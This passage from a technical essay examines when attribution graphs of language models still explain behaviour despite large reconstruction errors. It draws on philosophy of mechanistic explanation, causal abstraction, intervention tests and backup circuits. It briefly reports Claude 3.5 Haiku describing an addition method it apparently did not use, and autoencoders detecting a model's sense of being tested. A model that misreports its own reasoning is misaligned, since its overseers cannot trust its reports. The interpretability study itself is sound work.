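The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, so it represents features that a wider autoencoder would learn. At about 16,000 features, the curve gives a total error of 0.31, of which this term is 0.125. At about a million features, the total is 0.22 and this term is 0.033. The nonlinear part was about half of the total at the smaller width, or about 0.155, and we can assume it stays constant. The table shows the resulting shares of the error.

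| Part of the error | 16,000 features | 1 million features | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features that a wider dictionary would learn | 40% | 15% | Placeholder |
| Rest of the linear part | 10% | 14% | Probably a placeholder, for dense structure or very rare features |
| Nonlinear part | 50% | 71% | Mostly artefact, possibly with some structure that features cannot express |

On these figures, the placeholder makes up at least half of the smaller autoencoder's error and at least 29 per cent of the larger one's. The artefact makes up at most the rest, provided that introduced error is never linear. As dictionaries grow, the total error falls but the artefact's share of it rises, because researchers find the missing features first.

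The estimate depends on a lower limit of 0.186, which Shi and colleagues point out is beyond the range of the autoencoders anyone measured. The estimate also covers only one layer of one model. Results from the medical autoencoders suggest that the limit depends partly on the training text. If so, missing features may make up more of the error than the table implies.

These figures also measure shares of variance rather than influence on an answer. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on vectors that represent concepts, in which one component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When researchers swapped this component for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5 per cent. A small amount of missing structure could therefore account for most of an error node's influence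 or almost none of it.

No comparable breakdown exists for transcoders. Results with skip connections show that transcoder errors include real MLP output, and the experiment with known neurons shows that some error remains even when the transcoder could express everything. An error node in an attribution graph is therefore probably part placeholder and part artefact, but researchers don't yet know how much of it is each.

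## When leaving out detail is abstraction and when it is a gap

For some questions, it may not matter what an error node contains. Every good explanation leaves out most of what happens inside a system, and omitting something that has no bearing on the question is harmless, even if nobody knows what it is. But researchers need a way to distinguish these omissions from ones that leave the question unanswered. Philosophers have approached this problem mainly by debating whether adding detail always improves a mechanistic explanation.

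### The charge against mechanists

Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, describe an objection to the mechanistic account of explanation. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. According to mechanists, a model is complete only if it describes everything about the mechanism.
2. Adding a true detail about the mechanism therefore always improves the explanation.
3. But scientists usually leave details out, and many of their explanations are none the worse for it.
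4. The mechanistic account is therefore wrong about scientific explanation.

Some mechanists had invited this reading. In 2011 the philosopher David Kaplan wrote that, all else being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Craver denies holding such a view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that he has long accepted that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. The notes then ask how we should think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever achieve. The question is fair because if details are omitted only for practical reasons, a shorter explanation is always a compromise, whereas the critics think it can be better in itself.

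Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue this for explanations that depend on a pattern of connections. Biologists often ignore what the connected things are and treat them as points in a graph. They find the coherent feed-forward loop, for example, in many cells. In this loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. When X comes on, Z comes on only after Y's product has built up, but when X goes off, Z stops at once, so a brief signal does not switch Z on. Naming the molecules would not make the delay easier to understand, and it would obscure that other cells produce the same delay with different molecules.

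Physicists often study very different materials with one highly simplified model, called a minimal model. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that such a model explains because of a separate account of why the materials all behave alike, which shows that the details distinguishing them are irrelevant. Most philosophers would say instead that the model explains because it shares some important features with the real materials. If Batterman and Rice are right, the explanation doesn't work by describing a mechanism at all.

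An example from neuroscience is closer to the study of language models. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a vertical bar, but less strongly if a horizontal bar appears on top of it. In 1992 David Heeger explained this with an equation:

$$\bar{E}_i = \frac{E_i}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j E_j} .$$

Here $E_i$ is the response that a neuron's own input would produce, the sum covers all the neurons in its neighbourhood, and $\sigma^2$ is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\sigma^2$ is 2 and the vertical bar produces a response of 8 in the neuron and none in its neighbours. The result is 8/10, or 0.8. If a horizontal bar then excites the neighbours by a total of 10, the result falls to 8/20, or 0.4.

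By Craver's standards, the sum looks like a placeholder, since it doesn't specify how the neighbours suppress the neuron. But in 2012 Heeger and Matteo Carandini reviewed evidence that the same equation fits many neural systems, including the retina and the olfactory systems of invertebrates, and that these systems implement it in different biophysical ways. They concluded that the systems share a computation but not a mechanism. A neuroscientist who filled in the sum for each system would have several unrelated descriptions and no explanation of why one equation fits them all. The reason may be that dividing by the neighbours' activity makes neurons' signals less redundant, which is useful in any sense organ.

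### Craver and Kaplan's reply

Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that mechanists don't need the first premise. In their view, a description should include everything relevant to the phenomenon, which is much less than everything about the mechanism. They call this standard Salmon-completeness, after Wesley Salmon. Craver had already proposed a similar standard in 2007. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes his statement that good explanations of this kind describe "all and only" the relevant components and features. The "only" means that irrelevant details count against a description.

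Whether a detail is relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. Craver and Kaplan treat phenomena as contrasts, of the form "P rather than P′", so a detail can be essential to one question about a nerve impulse and irrelevant to another question about the same impulse. To explain why a neuron fired rather than staying silent, we need to know about the stimulus that pushed it past its threshold. To explain why the impulse peaked at 40 millivolts rather than 20, we need to know the concentrations of sodium inside and outside the cell.

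They therefore replace "more details are better" with "more relevant details are better". Other things being equal, the model that includes more of the factors relevant to P rather than P′ explains that contrast better.

Craver and Kaplan agree that abstract models have virtues, but don't count these as explanatory. A simple model is easier to teach and calculate with, and it may apply to more systems, but a model could have all these advantages without explaining anything. Craver and Kaplan also apply the demand for completeness to scientists' knowledge as a whole rather than to single models. A scientist can use a very sparse model of a mechanism and still understand it well, because she can turn to other models for what this one leaves out.

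This reply deals well with the feed-forward loop. The identity of the molecules makes no difference to whether Z responds late or at once, so a Salmon-complete description of that contrast would omit them. Normalization is a harder case. The way neighbours suppress a neuron may well be relevant to why its response halved, but it can't explain why such different systems obey the same equation. Mechanists and their critics are partly answering different questions here, and Craver and Kaplan themselves hold that which details are relevant depends on the question.

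### Objections to the reply

Kohár and Krickel think the reply needs modifying because treating phenomena as contrasts raises three problems. They call one the Odd Ontology Problem. The parts of a mechanism are supposed to make up the phenomenon, as movements of ions make up a nerve impulse. But a contrast includes something that did not happen, and it is hard to see how real ions could make up a contrast such as an impulse peaking at 40 millivolts rather than 20.

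The Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem is that each contrast would have its own mechanism. A single impulse would then involve as many mechanisms as there are things it might have done instead, whereas biologists speak of only one. The Ontic Completeness Problem is that Craver and Kaplan define Salmon-completeness for mechanisms themselves, but only a description of a mechanism can leave out any of the mechanism's parts.

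All three problems go away if the contrast belongs to the explanation and not to the world. The neuron then has one mechanism, which produces one impulse, and people select different facts about it to answer different questions. In his conference slides *mechanistic explanatory texts*, Kohár describes such an answer as a text that contains only information relevant to the contrast. He adds that people can construct these texts from incomplete descriptions of a mechanism. For attribution graphs, this means that researchers could fully explain one contrast without a full description of what the model did.

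To decide which facts are relevant, Kohár and Krickel compare the mechanism that produced P with one that would have produced P′. They measure the distance between the two by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. They illustrate this with words, where turning "dogged" into "froggy" takes four single-letter edits. If two mechanisms have the same constituents, the distance is zero. The parts that need editing are the natural candidates for explaining why P occurred rather than P′.

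In Craver's method, researchers change a part and observe the whole, then change what the whole is doing and observe the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich defend a version of this method in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* against critics who say it misapplies Woodward's theory of intervention. In that theory, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing it changes, but nobody can change a whole without also changing some of its parts. This problem is less serious for language models, because researchers usually test how a feature affects a later output, which is ordinary cause and effect.

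Another objection concerns how far down an explanation should go. Kohár and Krickel note that the activity of the hippocampus is clearly relevant to spatial memory, while the interactions between quarks clearly are not. But the hippocampus consists of cells, which consist of molecules, and eventually of quarks. If the parts of a relevant part are always relevant too, then asking for more relevant details means going all the way down to the quarks. Comparing mechanisms helps somewhat, since we have no reason to look inside a part that is the same in both cases, but it doesn't determine where to stop when the part differs.

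In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no adequate rule for telling abstraction from a gap. She considers a neuron that releases neurotransmitter when it is exposed to neurotransmitter. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels and ions. One could instead divide the neuron into four large chunks and say, truthfully, that each changes the state of the next. Or one could describe every atom. She calls the four-chunk model a carving error and the atomic model a zooming error. Both would pass as mechanistic explanations, because they describe organized parts that affect one another.

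Salmon-completeness would exclude much of the atomic model, since most of what individual atoms do makes no difference to whether the neuron releases anything. But it doesn't obviously exclude the four chunks, since each of them does make a difference. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they choose the size of a transcoder or decide which features to group, because several ways of dividing up a computation may be accurate, and asking which details are relevant won't always show which division is best.

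### How an omission can add information

Craver and Kaplan hold that many of the benefits of abstraction are not explanatory. Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), consider abstraction an inherent part of mechanistic explanation. They argue that even an ideally complete explanation involves abstraction, because it has to pick out the components and causal powers that produce a phenomenon general enough to occur in many cases. According to Clarke, philosophers who praise abstract explanations only appear to agree, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

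The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a procedure for finding the right amount of detail. We start with a detailed causal model that entails the event to be explained. We then remove a detail, or make it less specific, and check whether the model still entails the event. We repeat this until the model would no longer entail the event if we took out anything more. The remaining factors are those that made a difference.

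Strevens requires the different ways a model could be true to be causally similar, so that they form a continuous range. Without this restriction, we could make almost any model less specific by adding "or" and an unrelated cause. If a generalization covers cases that work in very different ways, an explanation that relies on it is incomplete until somebody explains why it holds in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes endorse this verdict but express doubt that his theory fully accounts for it.

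*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* argues that the preference for abstract explanations is a preference for information. The paper divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened beforehand, and a link, which is a conditional connecting the base to the event being explained. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, and anyone else's cough would have done the same. The most informative explanation combines the base "Bob coughed" with the link "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". Replacing "Bob" with "someone" loses information in the base but adds it in the link, because the general conditional implies the one about Bob and also covers everyone else.

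The more general link is better only if it is true. If the conductor has a grudge against Bob and doesn't mind other people's coughs, leaving Bob out was a mistake. So we have to know something about a detail's effects before we can safely omit it.

The paper also shows why some vague words are not abstractions. "Cyanide causes death" becomes more informative if we replace "cyanide" with the name of the whole chemical group it belongs to, assuming the wider claim is true. Replacing it with "poison", meaning anything that causes disturbances in organisms, makes the claim less informative because we then learn very little about which substances to avoid. Craver makes a similar complaint about filler terms. Both replacements are more general than "cyanide", but only the group's name specifies a cause independently of its effect.

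Showing that an explanation includes everything relevant is a separate matter. Baetu, in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), proposes building a mathematical model from the known components and their properties, and checking whether it produces the phenomenon. Running a replacement model without its error terms is a test of this kind, though it doesn't show which questions a failure affects.

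### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists have developed a more exact way to say when a simple model is faithful to a complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces some of these rules, for instance by holding a variable at 3. A neural network is a causal model with an enormous number of variables, and a readable explanation of it is another with only a few.

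Let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the simple one. We need a function $\tau$ that translates any state of $L$ into a state of $H$, and a function $\omega$ that translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The simple model is an exact abstraction if

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in $H$. "Solve" means working out the values of all the variables after the intervention. We can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and we must get the same answer either way.

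Geiger and colleagues show that such an abstraction can always be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable.

For example, a network might have three features with activations $a$, $b$ and $c$, and output "D" whenever $a+b+c$ is more than 5. Our simple model has a single variable $S$, which stands for the total, and outputs "D" whenever $S$ is more than 5. If we set the features to 1, 2 and 4, the network outputs "D", and so does the simple model with $S$ set to 7. The two also agree for every other setting of the features. We could simplify further by merging the values of $S$ into "more than 5" and "5 or less".

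Suppose the network also has a second output, which depends only on $c$ and comes on whenever $c$ is more than 2. No rule based only on $S$ can predict this output, because the settings (1, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 1) both have a total of 7, but the output is on only for (1, 2, 4). To predict it, we would have to keep $c$ separate and merge only $a$ and $b$. Whether we can legitimately merge all three features therefore depends on which output we want to explain, much as Craver and Kaplan would expect.

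Real networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers estimate how close they come. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one prompt but set part of it to the value that part had on a different prompt. They do the same to the corresponding variable in the simple model, and count how often the network's output agrees with the simple model's.

Geiger and colleagues distinguish abstraction, which discards information, from a translation into new variables that keeps all of it. The features' activations alone don't determine an MLP's output, but together with the reconstruction error they do. Their framework allows a researcher to drop a variable only by building its effects into the rules for the variables it influences. Deleting an error node doesn't meet this condition, because it removes the node's effects too. The local replacement model keeps those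 effects, but only as constants.

Causal abstraction does not solve Franklin-Hall's problem, because a model that divides a neuron into four chunks could satisfy its condition perfectly. The condition rules out explanations that don't match what the network does, but researchers still have to choose among the rest.

### A test for omissions

Together, these accounts suggest a test that starts by stating the contrast to be explained, P rather than P′. Omitting an item is abstraction if the item makes no difference to that contrast, but leaves a gap if it does.

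According to Craver and Kaplan, relevance is relative to a contrast, and causal abstraction suggests how to check whether an omitted item is relevant. Researchers can vary the item over the values it might realistically take, let the rest of the model respond, and see whether P ever changes to P′. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the item, so an unidentified item may be harmless to omit. Omitting a well-understood item may still leave a gap, though a researcher can fill it by looking the item up.

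The test supports the common practice of grouping several features in an attribution graph into a supernode, which is drawn as one node. Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features for the word "digital" in a prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group that the model completes with the acronym "NDAG". The features were not identical, but only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym.

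Because influences in the graph simply add, the arrow from a supernode $G$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{G\to t} = \sum_{s\in G} A_{s\to t} .$$

The total is exact, like the leakage current in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, but nobody can recover the separate contributions from it. That doesn't matter here, because the explanation only has to show why the acronym has a D in that position rather than some other letter. A different mixture of the three features that gave the same push towards D would have produced the same acronym. The supernode is therefore an abstraction, like $S$ in the example above.

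Leaving out the differences among the three features might be a gap when explaining another contrast. If someone asked why the model described the group as a technology company rather than a bank, those differences might matter, as $c$ did for the second output. A good explanation of the acronym could still list the three features in its base, but its link would mention only features that promote an initial D.

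Researchers can also check a supernode directly by weakening one member and strengthening another so that the total push towards D stays the same. If the acronym changes, the grouped features have different functions. This check is useful because researchers often group features by their labels, which may be wrong.

An error node with high influence is a harder case. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers to the Dallas prompt. The model chooses the answer with the highest total.

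| Source of the score | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Error node | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The error node has a high influence on the answer because it supplies half of the score for "Austin", but it raises the score for "Sacramento" by the same amount. The features therefore account for the whole 4-point lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento". We can leave the error unexplained and still have a good answer to why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

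The same error node leaves a gap if we ask why the model named the capital rather than the state. Without the node, "Texas" would win by 6 to 5. Something in the error favours capital cities in general, and researchers can't explain this choice until they know what it is.

High influence is therefore a good reason to test an error node, but it doesn't settle whether the node matters to a particular question. An error with low influence could matter more. If one answer led another by 1 point, and an error had added 2 points to the leading answer, the other answer would lead without that error.

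Setting an error to zero is a convenient start, but the model may never produce a zero error, so substituting errors from comparable prompts is more realistic. Substitution also suits questions that compare two prompts, such as why the model answers "Austin" for Dallas but "Sacramento" for a city in California. Researchers can calculate the error vectors on both prompts. An error that is the same on both is part of their shared background, however large it is, but if it differs in a way that affects the two answers, the features alone don't explain the contrast.

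Researchers also have to test error nodes in groups as well as individually, starting with all of them together, because testing one at a time can miss their effect. Two error nodes might each be sufficient to keep "Austin" ahead, in which case the answer would change only if both were removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes discuss a similar case, in which Billy's stone shatters a bottle that Suzy's stone would have shattered anyway. The bottle would still break without Billy's throw, so his throw seems to make no difference.

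When removing an error changes the answer, the graph has a gap. If the error was only correcting the transcoder, the graph needs a more accurate feature, not an additional one.

The test also depends on choosing a suitable contrast. Almost any graph could explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "banana", because nearly everything in the prompt makes "banana" unlikely. A researcher who chose the contrast after seeing the graph could pick one for which the errors happened to cancel out. It is better to choose the contrast beforehand, and to use mistakes the model might plausibly have made.

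## When a graph with large errors still explains

An attribution graph with influential error nodes can still answer a particular question, because the errors may favour the competing answers equally. But the graph could still be a poor explanation, since its features might misdescribe what the original model does. A graph with large errors explains an answer if it meets four conditions:

1. The question is a stated contrast: why P rather than P′?
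2. The errors do not account for that contrast.
3. Interventions on the original model confirm the steps that the explanation names.
4. The explanation marks its gaps.

None of these four conditions limits the size of the errors or sets a minimum replacement score. A graph can meet all four or fail any of them, whether its score is high or low.

### A stated contrast

Without a stated contrast, it is unclear which part of a graph is the explanation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contains features for "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". But in graphs of this kind, only a modest share of the influence on the answer passes through features for the planned word. The researchers think much of the rest comes from features that promote articles in general, "a" as well as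 "an".

Those features explain why the model wrote an article rather than, say, an adverb, while the accountant features explain why it wrote "an" rather than "a". If we asked why the model wrote "an" without naming an alternative, a summary of the most influential paths would explain why it wrote an article and might not mention the accountant features.

Some researchers build the contrast into the graph. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. Its graphs have features only for what the training changed, and treat these features as acting through the base model's computation. In one example, the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders what it just said, and the largest contributors are features that promote backtracking words. The graph omits most of what the model does, but this doesn't matter if the question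 is what the training changed.

### A refusal with no visible source

In the request with scrambled spelling, the errors do account for why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused rather than complied. The user asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, and many of the words have jumbled letters and stray capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so whatever information from those words reached the refusal features probably passed through the errors, and the graph doesn't identify it.

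The later part of the graph can show that the refusal features promoted the opening words of the reply, which correctly explains why the reply began with a refusal and not with code. On its own, however, this is close to saying that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has a memory-encoding function. We already knew that the model refused, and a feature identified only by its effect on refusals adds very little.

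They would learn more if they also knew what else activates the feature. Haiku's "can't answer" features are separate from its features for harmful requests. If harmful-request features drove the refusal, then the model refused because it recognized the request as harmful, not because it couldn't read the sentence. The later part of the graph could show which reason applies, even though the earlier part is nearly all errors.

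The graph still could not show which words revealed that the request was harmful. Researchers could first scramble a harmless request in the same way. If the model refused that too, the spelling alone might cause the refusals. If it complied, they could copy the error vectors from the harmful request into the harmless one and see whether the model then refused. A refusal would show that the errors carry the relevant information, though not what that information is.

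### What an intervention can confirm

An arrow in the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in that model, but some of these tests are almost certain to succeed.

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, that B excites C, and that C makes the word X more likely. Ameisen and colleagues test such chains with constrained patching. They change A, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs at those values until the range ends. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run. B then receives A's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, the same calculation that produced the graph's arrow from A to B.

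In a hypothetical example where A has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, the arrow is 3. If the researchers change A's activation to −2, B's input falls by 6, regardless of how the model's own MLPs would have responded. The graph and the intervention are guaranteed to agree if the range ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free".

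The knock-on effects on C and X are a real test, because the layers after the range run normally. Lindsey and colleagues note that the prediction can fail there because mechanisms the graph missed may overwhelm the effect, or because the original model may not contain the indirect path. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, but this may have been close to automatic, depending on the layers involved. The better evidence for a Texas step is that the model answered "Sacramento" when the team replaced Texas with California.

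Another way to test for knock-on effects is to block them and see what remains. In the study of "a" and "an", when the correct article was "an", removing the features for the planned word made it less likely. When the model had wrongly preferred "a", raising these features to five times their usual activation made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The researchers then froze all the other features, so that these features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence therefore runs through intermediate features, as the graphs indicate.

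The same study includes an explanation that fails the condition on interventions. The explanation is that the larger Qwen-3 models, when completing a rhyming couplet, compose the second line to lead up to the rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku doing in one poem. Rhyme features at the end of the first line do influence the last word of the second. When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme features and boosted those for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly high rate given that they ordinarily rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

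So the features do influence the rhyme. But with the intervention still in place, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often from the original line and from the line they wrote during the intervention. If they had also adapted the rest of the line, the second should have made the new rhyme easier to reach. The interventions confirmed that the models prepare a rhyme in advance, but not that they adapt the rest of the line to it.

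Interventions can also confirm that a step matters without confirming that its label is right. Šekrst and Geld make this point about natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in sentences. The autoencoders described some states as the model's belief that it was being tested. When the developers edited prompts to make them more or less realistic, their measure of this belief moved in the expected direction. But it would have moved the same way if the states only registered how artificial the prompt looked. To confirm a label, researchers need a case where rival labels lead to different predictions. For the lookup feature that researchers first labeled "sum ends in 5", 37+58 is such a case.

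### How accurate the predictions are

A few striking intervention results could be luck, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested whole graphs. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match exactly, averaged 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at showing which features affect which others most. But the comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative. The team also held the MLP outputs fixed over three layers for each test, so some of the agreement was probably automatic.

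A harder test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original, and compare everything that follows. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Let $t$ be the change in the original model and $p$ the change in the local replacement model. If $c$ is their cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of $p$ divided by the length of $t$, then

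$$\frac{\|p-t\|^2}{\|t\|^2} = 1 - 2rc + r^2 .$$

When $c$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 1, this equals 0.4. We would therefore expect the two results if the predicted change were the right size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the true one.

The direction gets gradually worse over later layers, and the size can be far off, perhaps because the local replacement model does not recompute the normalization denominators. An explanation with many steps therefore needs more checking than a short one, and confirming the first step is weak evidence for the last.

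Some features also seem more trustworthy than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of their features closely copy a single neuron. In the later layers, such features often account for about half of all activations or more. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, they responded to small changes in the input much as the MLP did, while the remaining features matched its responses less well. A step that depends on the remaining features is more likely to fail when researchers intervene.

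The strength of the intervention also matters. Setting a feature to zero often makes no meaningful difference to the answer, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the example with the acronym NDAG, one group is a single feature that promotes an A in the right position. Flipping its sign had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues activated the synonym features at six times their natural strength, although the answer switched at about four times.

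A simple calculation shows why this bears on the condition about errors. Suppose an answer leads its rival by $f+e$, where $f$ comes from the features that researchers change and $e$ from everything else, including the errors. If they multiply the features by $-m$, and nothing else responds, the lead becomes

$$e - mf ,$$

so the answer changes only when $m$ is greater than $e/f$. If it changes at $m=1$, half of the original lead came from elsewhere. If it changes only at $m=5$, five sixths did. In that case the researchers have found something that influences the contrast, but not most of what accounts for it. The rest need not be in the errors, since the graph may contain other features that favour the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features do play the roles their graphs suggest, and that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

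Researchers who report that interventions confirmed a graph should therefore specify how strong the interventions were. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats strength as part of the claim, so showing that an explanation matches a network under mild changes to internal variables is a different claim from showing that it matches under severe ones.

### Backup parts and circuit completeness

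Sometimes an intervention has little effect even though the graph is right, because another part of the model takes over. The best-known case predates attribution graphs and comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how OpenAI's GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when both names appear at the start of the sentence. They traced this to a circuit, a subset of the model's parts, with 26 attention heads. Three of these heads, the "name movers", copy "Mary" to the output.

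The researchers then knocked out all three name movers together by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. To their surprise, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name, had started copying it.

Wang and colleagues therefore wanted a circuit to be complete as well as faithful. Let $F(C)$ be the average lead of the correct name when the researchers knock out everything except the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be the lead in the whole model. The circuit is faithful if these are close, and theirs achieved 87 per cent of the model's lead of 3.56. It is complete if the two also stay close whenever the same parts are missing from both. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, the incompleteness score

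$$\left|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

should be small. This is a different idea from the completeness score of an attribution graph.

A main part and its backup form an OR gate, where either one is enough to produce the result. Suppose the main part produces a lead of 4 and also suppresses a backup that could produce the same lead. On a normal run the backup does nothing, so a circuit with only the main part has the same lead as the whole model and is perfectly faithful. If we remove the main part from both, the circuit's lead drops to 0, but the model's stays at 4 because the backup switches on. The incompleteness score is 4, the worst possible in this example.

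An attribution graph would normally leave this backup out, because it shows only active features. If the transcoder has no feature for the backup, the backup will appear as a change in the error when the main part fails. But the local replacement model holds the error constant, so it will wrongly predict that the answer changes. Ameisen and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction as a reason interventions may have less effect than a graph implies.

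There are far too many sets $K$ to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and all the incompleteness scores were small. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original lead, so even this very thorough circuit had large gaps under some interventions.

In another kind of OR gate, both parts are active. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual search methods miss these gates too. Removing one part doesn't change the output, so researchers discard it. The other part then becomes essential, so they keep it. Methods that estimate each part's effect from gradients tend to miss both, because a small change to either one doesn't affect the output.

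Researchers can find both parts by working in the opposite direction, starting from a run on an altered prompt, in which neither part does its job, and restoring one part at a time. Restoring either part brings back the result, so both show up. This procedure works poorly for AND gates, where restoring one part is not enough, so Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. They found that OR gates typically connect backups for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that are all necessary.

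Whether an explanation needs to include the backups depends on the question. The name movers are a large part of why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" rather than "John" in one sentence, and a head that would have taken over if they had failed is not part of the reason. But the backups are essential to explaining whether disabling the name movers would prevent the answer. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván point out that Wang and colleagues' formula requires a circuit to contain all its backups, a requirement they think can be argued either way.

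Their post also shows that the formula can give odd results. Suppose one node does the whole task, while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. A circuit with the first node and only one of the other two is incomplete, but removing that extra node makes it complete. An attribution graph may contain a similar pair if a transcoder feature overshoots and an error node corrects it. Removing the error node alone could then change the answer.

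Backup parts can take over when a part is removed, so a knockout that has no effect is only weak evidence against a step in a graph. Replacing the information a part carries, as in the swap of Texas for California, is often a better test than removing the part, because the part stays active and may keep suppressing its backup.

### Marking the gaps

An accurate explanation can still mislead readers if it doesn't show what it leaves out. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* lists the nodes of its graphs as tokens, active features and outputs, and describes the result as a "complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. But its transcoders make errors, which the paper calculates. Readers who rely on this description of the graph could easily believe that the features account for everything.

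Leaving errors out of a graph does not make a true explanation false. If the accountant features explain why the model wrote "an" rather than "a", they do so whether or not the graph includes the errors. But people use a published graph to answer more than one question, and unless it marks the gaps, they can't tell which other contrasts it leaves unexplained. Marking the error nodes is not enough, because some gaps, such as what produced the frozen attention patterns, have no node.

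### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly meets all four conditions. It has the pathway for the last digit, with its lookup feature for 6 and 9, and a second pathway for the rough size of the sum. In the second pathway, a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The two pathways combine to give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by flipping groups of features to the negative of their usual values. When they flipped the features for a final 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway hardly changed, and the model confidently answered 98. When they flipped the features for a final 9, it answered 91. Both answers have the right tens digit but the wrong last digit, as we would expect if the two pathways work separately. Flipping the rough-size features for either number weakened the size pathway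 and did not affect the last-digit pathway.

The graph therefore explains why the answer ends in 5, but not why the wrong digit was 8 in one case and 1 in the other. Adding the remaining digit to itself would account for the 98 the model gave without the 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. It wouldn't account for the answer without the 9, which was 91 rather than 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

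The graph also does not fully explain how the pathways combine. If the model picked the number closest to 92 with the right last digit, it would correctly answer 95. But after the intervention on the 6, the same rule would give 88, which is closer to 92 than the model's actual answer, 98. The label "near 92" is evidently too coarse to predict the answer. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the unchanged tens digit to other signals about the size of the sum.

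The best evidence about the last digit comes from a prompt that isn't obviously about addition. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year the model has to supply. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

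This also makes it probable, though not certain, that the addition graph meets the condition about errors. If the errors had fixed the last digit at 5 independently of the lookup feature, replacing the feature would not have changed the digit, unless the intervention was strong enough to override the errors. Substituting errors from sums with a different last digit would test this more directly, but the team describes only interventions that change features.

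Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplified diagram omits many features in the full graph that represent only that the prompt is about mathematics, or that make the model more likely to output any number. They call these features "boring", though essential. The features help to explain why the model answered with a number rather than a word, but not why the number was 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for that prompt showed the same features as before, with the two pathways running in parallel. Although the graph left part of the computation unexplained, it was a better guide here than Haiku's complete account of a procedure it apparently didn't use.

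### Conclusions from what a graph lacks

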